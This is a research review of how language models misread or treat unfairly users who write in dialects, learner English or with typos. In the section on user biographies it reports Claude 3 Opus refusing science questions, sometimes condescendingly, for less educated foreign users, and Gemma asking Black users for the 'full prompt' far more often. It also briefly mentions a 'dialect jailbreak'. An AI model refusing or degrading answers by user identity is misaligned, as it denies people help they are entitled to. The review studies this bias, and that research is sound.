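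All these benchmarks probably miss the misreadings that matter most to users. The two versions of each question are supposed to have the same answer, so a model can treat "She always be studying" as a slip for "She is always studying" and still answer correctly. Multiple-choice options also help, since a model can easily reject a misreading that fits none of them. The tenant who writes "My landlord be shutting off the heat" gives the model no such options. Testing whether models understand this "be" would require pairs of AAE sentences, such as "she be drunk" and "she drunk", with a different correct answer for each.

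### Regional slang

Vocabulary can also be hard to interpret, and grammar rules don't cover it. In Indian English, to "prepone" a meeting is to move it earlier. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tests seven small models on 377 slang terms from India and Australia. The test uses example sentences from Urban Dictionary and about 1,500 more written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each sentence has its slang term removed, and the models fill the gap.

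The models supplied the right term only 2% of the time, or 4% when the prompt asked for slang from the right country. When choosing from four terms, they were right 49% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They did better with Indian terms (54%) than with Australian ones (44%), even though most Australians speak English as a first language.

The low scores for filling the gap are weak evidence about comprehension. In a sentence like "Since the manager is leaving early, we have decided to ___ the meeting to 10 AM", most English speakers would write "move". That answer would be marked wrong, even though it shows that the reader understood the sentence. The models often made this kind of error, using a general expression instead of the regional one.

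The multiple-choice version is more informative, but it has no Standard English equivalent for comparison. It also tests whether a model can fit a term to a context, whereas a chatbot is given the term and has to work out what it means. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and three of the seven were an older type that fills gaps in text but doesn't chat.

### A shopping assistant that searched instead of answering

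Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and the jacket question in the first section comes from their study. They started with 30 of Amazon's published example questions, such as "Is this coffee maker easy to clean and maintain?" They used Multi-VALUE to convert each one into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singapore English. They then made every version, including the Standard English originals, progressively less formal by putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, then adding typing errors. They typed the resulting 720 prompts into the Amazon app by hand.

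They looked for two problems. A reply was "incorrect" if it contained false information or, for a question about a particular product, didn't point to the relevant text on the product page. It was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked access to something.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to prompts in African American, Indian and Singapore English than to those in Standard English. It also gave significantly more unsure replies to the Indian and Singapore English prompts. Appalachian and Chicano English showed no significant difference on either measure, but many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the Standard English originals because few of that dialect's rules applied.

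Typing errors worsened the results, and prompts that combined them with dialect had the highest rates of both problems. When a typing error turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus replied that such TVs "are known for their vintage aesthetic".

The clearest failure came when questions about a particular product left out "is", as AAE and Singapore English allow. Rufus got these wrong in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. When the question included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%).

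Rufus misread the customer's intent, because the customer wanted a fact about one jacket and Rufus responded as if they wanted to see more jackets. A likely reason is that people often leave out verbs when they type search terms, so "this jacket machine washable" looks like a search. The 144 prompts come from only six product questions, so the exact percentages could easily change with other questions. But the contrast is large, and the developers could probably fix this mistake without teaching Rufus anything else about dialect.

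The audit counts "Can you provide more details?" as poor service. That is reasonable for a question as clear as "This jacket machine washable?", but it would be less reasonable if typing errors made the prompt hard to read. The published results combine requests for clarification with claims of missing access, so they don't show how often Rufus asked users of each variety what they meant.

Harvey and colleagues also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. They tested it on 1,620 prompts. It too gave unsure answers more often when the prompt was in dialect, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to Amazon's software. The imitation had no access to product pages, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were correct.

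### Can models recognize dialect grammar?

A November 2026 study seems to point the other way. De Timmerman and colleagues tested whether models could detect five AAE features, such as habitual "be" and missing "is", in 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. The models checked for one feature at a time, with instructions on what to look for. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with and without "reasoning" (working through a problem in writing before answering).

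In the table, precision is the share of a model's detections that were right, recall is the share of real cases it found, and F1 combines the two. Each chat model was scored using instructions it had written for itself. The specialized classifier is an older program that other researchers trained on recordings from the same collection.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
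| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Specialized classifier | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With reasoning, Gemini identified nearly every dialect feature and raised few false alarms. The other two chat models often reported dialect features that weren't there. When they were given the researchers' instructions, nearly four out of five of their reports of a missing "-s" (as in "when he come down here") were wrong. A single linguist decided which answers were correct. Only 11 to 30 excerpts contained each feature, but the advantage of reasoning was too large to be due to chance.

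This shows that a model can identify a good deal of AAE grammar in real speech, but not that it uses this ability when someone asks for help. The test instructions named and defined the feature, while an ordinary user just writes "she be drunk" and expects the reader to understand. Su and Cardie found a similar gap between noticing ambiguity and acting on it.

In a second task, De Timmerman and colleagues asked the models to continue the conversations but did not mention dialect. Gemini with reasoning used at least one of the five features in 5.0% of its turns, compared with 14% of the turns spoken by people. These figures describe how Gemini writes, though, and a reader can fully understand AAE while replying in Standard English.

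*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) tested comprehension more directly by asking models to put AAE into Standard English. It used 346 texts from sources such as tweets, song lyrics and interviews, with Standard English versions by AAE speakers. One text began "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone". The human version has "Since Red is gone", while ChatGPT and GPT-4 both wrote "Since Red left", which is close but turns a present state into a past event. Overall, the models had more difficulty interpreting and producing AAE than Standard English. Those models are long out of date, but the method is worth repeating because it shows how a model interprets a sentence.

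### Larger and newer models

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, still finds differences in larger open models. It tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on over 17,000 real tweets in AAE.

 

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each tweet in Standard English, and the six models labelled both versions positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model.

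Any rewording would change some labels, so Gemini also translated each Standard English version back into AAE, a check that the multiple-choice benchmarks lack. Among tweets whose label was the same after this second translation, and whose new AAE version sounded natural to AAE speakers, Gemma 3 27B still labeled the Standard English version differently about 13% of the time. This makes random variation a less likely explanation. But nobody established the correct label for each tweet, so the models may have misjudged the Standard English version in some pairs. Translation may also have softened the tone of some tweets.

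The same six models tended to prefer Standard English when choosing how to continue a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Both continuations mean the same thing, so this preference is evidence of which English the models favour, not of whether they understood the first part.

Naming a dialect is a different skill from understanding it. In *DialectLLM* (2026), a small model that the researchers trained to identify dialects sometimes mistook Irish English for Scottish because both use "wee". A model could make that mistake and still understand a request for "a wee bit of help".

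Reasoning may narrow the gap. OpenAI's o1, the only model Lin and colleagues tested that was trained to reason at length, scored 2.6 points lower in AAE. GPT-4o scored 11.6 points lower when it answered directly and 4.3 points lower when told to think step by step. But the same instruction widened GPT-4's gap from 6.7 points to 11.5, so writing out the steps doesn't reliably help.

No published study seems to have repeated the matched tests on the strongest models of late 2026. These models would probably show small losses on such benchmarks, if only because they now answer nearly all the questions correctly. But those results wouldn't show how the models read a sentence like "My account been closed", where the answer depends on the dialect form.

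## Do models misread non-native writers more often?

Models do slightly worse with prompts from advanced learners of English than with prompts from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States. The gap probably widens as the writer's English gets weaker, but most of the evidence for that comes from imitated errors rather than learners' own writing. Some models also lost marks for answering in the wrong format or language, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model misread the prompt.

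### Prompts with a known intention

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *Native Design Bias*, collected about 12,500 prompts from 124 people, 86 of them non-native speakers. They divided the 38 native speakers into "Western native" speakers, who had learned English from native speakers from countries like Britain, the United States, Canada or Australia, and "non-Western native" speakers, who had learned it elsewhere.

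Each writer saw a task and the answer the model was supposed to give, then wrote the missing part of the prompt. In one task, the model must pick the reason a statement such as "We eat many people" makes no sense. The writer supplies three reasons, and the model should pick the third. Because the intended answer is fixed before the writing starts, this design comes closer to testing whether models recover intent than most of the dialect benchmarks do.

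The table gives average accuracy for five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. The first column covers five tasks with a definite answer. In the other task, writers wrote a product review to match a given star rating, and the model had to work out the rating.

| Writers | Tasks with a definite answer | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Western native | 86.6% | 73.7% |
| Non-Western native | 84.9% | 79.9% |
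| Non-native | 85.2% | 80.4% |

On the tasks with a definite answer, non-native writers were 1.4 points behind Western native ones. Non-Western native speakers did no better than non-native speakers, so which English someone speaks may matter more than whether it is their first language. But each set of examples had only two to five Western native writers and at most three non-Western native ones, so a single careless writer could noticeably change the result.

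The star ratings show the opposite pattern, and the gap is nearly five times as large. When GPT-4o misjudged a Western native speaker's review, it guessed too high about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for the other groups. In one such review, the writer said some mixed vegetables did not disappoint and meant four stars, but GPT-4o guessed five. This is only one task, but it shows that models can also misread Western native speakers.

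Reusens and colleagues give an example that shows how hard it is to say what counts as a misreading. For "We eat many people", a non-native speaker offered "Eating people is a crime" as the right reason and "People can't be eaten" as a wrong one. GPT-4o chose the second. They explain that the writer had translated that answer directly from another language and meant that eating people is physically impossible, which is false. But "can't" in English also means "mustn't", and on that reading GPT-4o's choice is sensible. A native speaker could have written the same ambiguous sentence.

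The small overall gap probably understates the problem for people with weaker English, because 72 of the 86 non-native writers rated themselves C1 or C2, the top two of the six levels on the standard European scale. Accuracy was higher for writers with better English, but only 14 people rated themselves below C1.

### Longer answers

Reusens and colleagues also had the models write story endings, news articles, paragraphs of research papers and paraphrases. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the results for fluency, coherence and relevance. Scores were similar for all three groups of writers, and the researchers conclude that differences between native and non-native prompts have little effect on such tasks. They suggest that the longer prompts and answers are part of the reason.

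However, an answer can be fluent and coherent without being what the writer wanted. The relevance rating should catch that, but the rating model read the same prompt as the model it rated and could have misread it in the same way. The result also depends on how the answers are scored. An earlier version of the study, also called *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely each answer matched the model's answer to the original prompt from the dataset. By that measure, models did better with the non-native writers, perhaps partly because those writers had stayed closer to the original wording when paraphrasing the prompts.

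*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026), a much larger test, found that poorer English does lower the quality of longer answers. It started with writing requests that real users had typed in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English several times, varying the content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The study then had 34 downloadable models answer 5,000 of these translations. The grading model was also given a good translation of the original request, so it could detect when an answer missed the point.

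Writing that was one level better in a single quality was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an improvement of about 0.21 points. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the worst to the best level in the most influential quality is associated with about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in model size.

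Not all of this is misreading, because some requests lost information in translation that no reader could fully recover. The instructions for the lowest level of content called for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". The effect of mechanics is better evidence of misreading, since a misspelled request usually still contains everything the user wanted to say. Mechanics had one of the two larger effects, and grammar had a smaller one. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was even associated with slightly worse answers.

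Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the organization of ideas. This fits their finding that models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes but did answer poorly organized requests with less organized text. It fits their results for overall quality less well, because mechanics mattered more than vocabulary there.

Real learners often make several kinds of error at once. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) describes tests that combined eight simulated varieties of learner English with typing errors. The combination usually lowered models' scores more than either did alone. This was clearest on tasks with a limited set of possible answers, while results on open-ended tasks were mixed.

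### Telling the model who is writing

Reusens and colleagues also instructed models to respond as if to a native speaker or as if to a non-native speaker. In half of the tests, this description of the writer was false. On tasks with a definite answer, average accuracy was lower with the "non-native" instruction, whether the writer was a native speaker or not.

Most of the loss came from one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its accuracy on native speakers' prompts fell from 88% when the instruction described them correctly to 63% when it called them non-native. GPT-4o stayed at 93% to 94% throughout. Sonnet had started answering in other languages, including Spanish for 668 prompts, but its choice of language was unrelated to the writer's own. Claude 3 Haiku explained its choices instead of just stating them, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if it mentioned both options.

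Reusens and colleagues describe this as a deeply embedded bias. Answering in Spanish is certainly a failure, and it rests on an assumption about the user that nothing in the prompt supports. But giving a fuller explanation is a reasonable way to follow the instruction. In neither case is there much sign that the model understood the prompt less well. (Whether models refuse to help people who say they are non-native is a question about charity rather than accuracy.)

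The 2024 version includes a test that the published version leaves out. The model first had to guess whether the writer was a native speaker, then do the task in the same chat. The GPT models cited grammatical errors and awkward phrasing as reasons for guessing "non-native". GPT-3.5's accuracy was then three points higher for native writers than for non-native ones, up from one point in the ordinary test. But guessing first lowered accuracy for both groups far more than it changed the gap between them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by nine points for both groups, and Sonnet's by about 24. Some models didn't follow the instruction to give a one-word guess, and Qwen often declined to guess. The test therefore doesn't show that models give worse answers because they recognize that the writer is non-native.

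### Misspelled instructions

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added simulated errors to translation instructions but left the text to be translated and the language names unchanged. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

The table shows how closely translation quality followed the similarity between the altered and original instructions. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as errors increased, though it wouldn't show how far it fell.

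| Type of change | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling by sound | Tranzlate thees from Czech to Ukrainian | 0.75 |
| Common misspellings | Tranzlate dhiss from Czech to Ukrainian | 0.49 |
| Very informal wording | change lang Czech -> Ukrainian | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrasing | Make this text in Ukrainian from Czech | 0.18 |

Misspellings lowered translation quality, but simplified phrasing of the kind a beginner might use made little difference. With one of the four instructions tested, simplified phrasing tended to improve the translation.

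When scores fell, the translations themselves often stayed much the same, but the models followed instructions less well. For example, they repeated the source text, added "here is your translation" or used the wrong language. The automatic scoring penalized extra sentences that a human reader might not mind. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

The researchers also scrambled some instructions until people couldn't read them, as in "Reaajaky fgo trormm". The models sometimes asked for clarification, but they frequently translated the passage anyway. This was usually a good guess, because a text with the names of two languages next to it can hardly be a request for anything else. Few requests have such an obvious purpose when the instruction is unreadable, which limits what the study can show about learners.

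The choice of instruction mattered more than most of the realistic errors. Some correctly spelled instructions did worse than others with a few mistakes, and the best instruction for one model could be the worst for another. For instance, GPT-4o-mini did well with an instruction divided by "###" marks, which the other models tended to copy into their answers.

This puts people with little chatbot experience at a disadvantage. Someone who is also still learning English may choose a poor instruction and then misspell it, and be affected by both problems. Researchers and companies can test many prompts and keep the best, but Schmidtová and colleagues note that ordinary users are unlikely to do this. The usual advice to write longer, more detailed prompts may also work less well for learners, because longer instructions offer more places to make mistakes, and in this study short ones generally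 worked better when they contained errors. A translation request loses little by being short, but a request for an email to a landlord would suffer from missing details, and the user may not know which ones the model needs.

### Typing errors in messages to a doctor

Mistakes like these could do more harm in medicine. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4, on 208 health questions altered in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. The changes included typing errors and extra spaces, to represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and more dramatic or hesitant wording.

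The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. A model can give different advice when asked the same question twice, so they subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the question unchanged. Most of the dialect studies lack this useful check.

Typing errors changed the advice about managing at home in 7.0% more cases than simply asking again did, and dramatic language changed it in 12.9% more. Dramatic language also pushed the advice towards less care, increasing changes of that kind by 6.5 percentage points. Typing errors didn't clearly do so, since the increase was only 1.0 point, well within the margin of error. They seem mainly to have made the advice less predictable, which is still worrying for a patient who gets only one answer.

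A second test used about 1,300 clinical cases, some presented as conversations. Typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, but accuracy fell by about as much when the researchers put the text in lower case or changed the patient's gender in cases where gender was medically irrelevant. If almost any change lowers accuracy by about seven points, the drop is weak evidence of a problem specific to limited English. Many of the cases came from a well-known set of exam questions, so the models may have done better on the originals partly because they had seen them in training. Gourabathina and colleagues present the results as evidence that the models are brittle in general, rather than that any one change has a predictable effect.

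*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports unstable answers for simulated users with various first languages. However, those users differed in education and conversational style too, and their final question stayed the same, so the results don't isolate the effect of non-native wording.

### Correct English with the wrong meaning

Unlike the simulations, *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied real beginners trying to say something of their own. In the study, 157 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a South Korean middle school used a chatbot to help them write in English about places in their town and similar subjects. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo and later GPT-4o mini. Over six weeks, the pupils sent it nearly 15,000 messages, about a third of which mixed Korean and English.

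Most of the chatbot's errors came from mixed sentences that left something out, such as the subject. Korean speakers often omit the subject when the context makes it clear, but English normally requires one. When pupils asked for help with such sentences, the chatbot sometimes misunderstood what they meant and produced English that was ungrammatical or had a different meaning.

Suppose a pupil writes something like "went to the temple and liked it." "I went to the temple and liked it" and "My family went to the temple and liked it" are both correct English, but only the pupil knows which is true. A model can correct the grammar on its own, but to find out what the pupil meant, it needs either context or a question such as "Who went?"

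The chatbot was designed to guide pupils step by step, and it did ask questions, but the published examples are about grammar. In one, it tells a pupil that "would like to" needs a subject and suggests adding "you". That may well have been right in context, but the chatbot could have asked who the pupil meant.

Another pupil wrote "I want to introduce Poeun art hole" and wanted to add a relative clause because the teacher required one. The chatbot produced "I want to introduce a place that is Poeun art hole." The new sentence has the required clause but is awkward, and it keeps "hole", where the pupil presumably meant "hall".

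The researchers' own measure of success also misses changes in meaning. GPT-4o judged 82.3% of the sentences it checked to be grammatically correct, but Myung and colleagues don't report how many matched what the pupil meant or how often meanings changed. Their study therefore shows that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. Pupils with lower marks expressed confusion or annoyance about three times as often as those with the highest marks, and many of them kept answering the chatbot's hints with "I don't know". They could at least have answered a question in Korean about what they meant.

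### Do these findings apply to dialects?

Misspellings are the best-studied problem for learners, but how models handle them is a poor guide to how they handle dialect. The larger models that Lin and colleagues tested did better on misspelled Standard English than on African American English. A model can usually fix a misspelling by finding the nearest ordinary word, but replacing "she be drunk" with the nearest Standard English sentence changes its meaning.

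For the same reason, the reassuring result about simplified phrasing may not carry over to dialect. A model can treat "Make this text in Ukrainian" as a rough attempt at Standard English without losing any meaning. But as it gets better at this kind of repair, it may also become more likely to remove a meaningful "be" or "been" from an AAE speaker's request. None of these studies tested whether models that handle learners' errors well do worse on dialect sentences of this kind.

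The Korean result is more likely to apply, at least to some varieties. Singapore English also lets speakers omit a subject that is clear from context, so a model could fill in the wrong person there too. The model would then have changed the writer's meaning while correcting something that wasn't a mistake.

Dialect speakers and learners may also need different remedies. Speakers of a dialect share its rules, so a model can learn them once and apply them to all those speakers. If it has to ask an AAE speaker what "she be drunk" means, the user has to explain something the model should have learned. Learners' errors vary with their first language and level, and the same learner may use a form correctly in one sentence and wrongly in the next. Even a model that had learned all the common errors would sometimes be unable to tell whether a learner chose a word deliberately, and it would then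 be reasonable to ask.

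## Do models treat writers of nonstandard English less charitably?

Language models consistently rate people who write in dialect as less educated and less employable than people who write the same thing in Standard English. There is much less evidence that they read those people's requests less charitably, because most studies ask models to judge writers rather than help them. The clearest signs of uncharitable treatment come from a test that kept the question the same and changed only the description of the user.

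### The same question with a different biography

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three models from 2024 to answer 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They asked every question both without a biography and after a short first-person biography that varied the user's education, command of English or country. Because the question itself stayed the same, a worse answer couldn't come from misreading a dialect or a learner's mistakes in it.

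The table gives accuracy on the science questions for four of the biographies.

| Model | No biography | Educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated American | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian, but by only 4 for a less educated American and 1 for an educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. With a second set of biographies, Claude's accuracy again fell, by about 16 points for less educated Iranians and 11 to 13 for less educated Chinese users, so the drop doesn't depend on the text of one biography.

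Llama 3's result may well reflect the details of the particular biographies used. The model did worse with the educated American in the table than with the less educated one, yet it scored about 90% with two other biographies of educated Americans. Such details can evidently matter more than the trait a biography describes, and the study used only one or two biographies for each kind of user.

All three models answered the misconception questions less accurately when given biographies of non-native speakers. The researchers produced these biographies by asking GPT-4 to describe someone who "speaks poor English", so the result may not apply to fluent learners.

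Claude also declined to choose an answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users. Its rate was 3.6% with no biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, so the increase required both traits. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often with a biography than without one.

The researchers judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users. If that share held for less educated foreign users, about one in twenty of Claude's replies to them were refusals of this kind. In some refusals, Claude cited the user's background and wrote "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. This is uncharitable, because a correct answer about science doesn't become misleading when the user has less schooling.

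Other replies look like a different mistake, confusion about whose voice to use. One contained the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", and another began "I tink da monkey gonna learn". The prompt didn't explain what the biography was for, and a first-person biography can look like a part to play. Claude may have answered as the person in the biography, in which case some of its wrong answers could have been part of the act. A real user would still find the reply insulting.

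Refusal rates also depend heavily on the instructions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models various personas and found that several models refused much more often when the prompt didn't require an answer. With such prompts, Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the time and Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time on a task about judging offensive language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used only one instruction, to pick one of the answers, so their 10.9% refusal rate could be quite different in ordinary chat.

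Few people describe themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots with a memory feature keep facts about their users from earlier conversations and give the model similar information.

### A newer model that asked for the full prompt

The closest follow-up on newer models varies race and nationality instead of education and command of English. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia to Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Some prompts included a user biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American English (AAE) or Singapore English. The wording of each sentence opening was the same in every version of the prompt.

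Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the task 1,743 times, but only 38 of these replies were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt". The table shows where these occurred. The percentages assume that each of the six prompt versions had the same number of replies.

| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | Approximate share of replies |
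|---|---|---|
| Biography of a Black user | 630 | 29% |
| Biography of a White or Singaporean user (two versions combined) | 848 | 19% |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singapore English | 16 | 1% |

Many of these soft refusals are close to clarifying questions. One of the sentence openings was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and a careful reader might ask whether the rest was missing. Haq and Saldías count such replies as failures because they give the user extra work. Each reply may be reasonable on its own, but asking Black users so much more often than White users about identical text is hard to justify.

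The study also describes a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect makes the model more compliant. For AAE, this holds only when compared with the biographies. Gemma gave slightly more soft refusals to the AAE instruction than to the plain Standard English one, and only the Singapore English instruction clearly reduced soft refusals. The AAE wording was a poor imitation ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"). It also changed only the instruction, so the study can't show how Gemma treats a whole request in AAE.

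A stated identity still affected one of two newer models, but dialect wording alone made little difference. The results from these small models don't show whether the large gaps in Claude 3 Opus persist in its successors.

### Judging a speaker from a sentence

In a larger group of studies, models judge people from their writing. These studies build on the matched guise technique, which psychologists developed around 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often made by the same person, and rate the speaker's character. If the ratings differ, the listeners must be reacting to the language variety.

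Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique for language models and called it matched guise probing. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy" in Standard English. For each adjective x, the comparison across n pairs is

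q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ P(x | AAE version) / P(x | Standard English version) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with Standard English. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.02 after the AAE version and 0.01 after the Standard English one, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. The method can detect an association that would never appear openly in the model's output.

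*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024) tested 12 language models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for bias against speakers of African American English (AAE). When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained AAE without naming the group, the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of Standard English speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of Standard English speakers.

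Larger models predicted African American English text better than smaller ones but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern still holds, making models better at predicting dialect text won't by itself make them more charitable toward the people who write it.

### Were the tweets a fair comparison?

The paired tweets come from the collection that Harvey and colleagues criticized for mixing dialect with informality and profanity. They argue that it shouldn't be used for matched guise probing at all. Models tend to respond to toxic text with more toxic text, so extra swearing could produce adjectives like "rude" whatever the dialect. Some of the Standard English versions are also absurdly formal. In one, the slang "swerve" became "I would request you that you stop".

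Hofmann and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating the tests with untranslated tweets from the larger corpus that Harvey and colleagues recommend. The results were broadly the same, but those tweets differ in topic and perhaps in swearing. Tests of single features, including habitual "be", a missing "is" or "are", and unstressed "been", give a better answer. Each feature strengthened the stereotyped associations, and none involves profanity.

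In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration instead of using the tweets. He then made an AAE version of each text by applying nine documented features of the dialect. He asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the texts and their writers. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

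| Judgement | Change for AAE (percentage points) | Models showing a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Has a professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is an educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Writes a credible message | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Is angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest effects aren't necessarily the most worrying. A model that rates "gon'" and "ain't" as unprofessional may only be reflecting how many employers would react. The lower ratings for intelligence and credibility are harder to excuse, because the content was the same. When the writers used AAE, Llama 4 Maverick classified 22% of them as having been in prison, compared with none when they used Standard English.

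The method probably exaggerates the size of these differences. The prompt told models to answer "yes" if a statement was more likely true than not, so a model that put the chance of someone being educated at 52% for one version and 49% for the other would switch from "yes" to "no". Törnberg also gave the models ten texts at a time, mixing both varieties. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that three models mostly showed small to moderate bias when they rated AAE and Standard English tweets separately, and more bias when they rated them together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. The researchers used the disputed tweet pairs, but the objection matters less here because the tweets were the same in both settings.

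A chatbot normally reads one user's message at a time, so the smaller, separate ratings better match how it is used. The side-by-side results matter more for tasks such as ranking job applicants.

### German dialects and Nigerian English

Studies of other varieties help show whether this bias is only about race or profanity. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They paired each passage with a standard German translation that a native speaker had checked. Encyclopedia articles contain little slang or swearing, so they avoid most of the problem with the tweets.

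In one task, ten models assigned adjectives to two writers, one using a German dialect and the other standard German. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the dialect writer got every stereotypical adjective and the standard German writer got every opposite one. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives about education. In another task, models recommended jobs or homes for the two writers, and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on choices about education, such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. A high score means the model nearly always chose the same way, which could happen even if it judged the writers to be only slightly different.

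Bui and colleagues also replaced the dialect passages with standard German full of random errors. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against dialect than against the errors, although for some traits the difference wasn't significant in every model. The models must be responding to something about dialect beyond its distance from standard German. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for AAE.

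Telling the model that someone writes in dialect usually produced more bias than showing the model the person's dialect. In the earlier study, by contrast, naming African Americans produced flattering adjectives. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups without doing the same for Bavarians.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared two varieties from the same country, Nigerian Pidgin and the more prestigious Nigerian Standard English. They measured how strongly ten open models associated each variety with positive and negative adjectives about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse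 as the relationship became closer.

The prestige of a variety therefore seems to matter as well as the group it belongs to. But the 260 sentences began as tweets from the disputed collection. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so they may not be typical of what Nigerians write.

### What speakers think of the replies

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a model's replies to users rather than judgements like these. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singapore English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales.

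Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, replies to the other eight scored on average:

| Quality | Difference |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% worse |
| Stereotyping | 19% worse |
| Condescension | 15% worse |
| Understanding of the message | 9% worse |
| Naturalness | 8% worse |
| Respect | 10% better |
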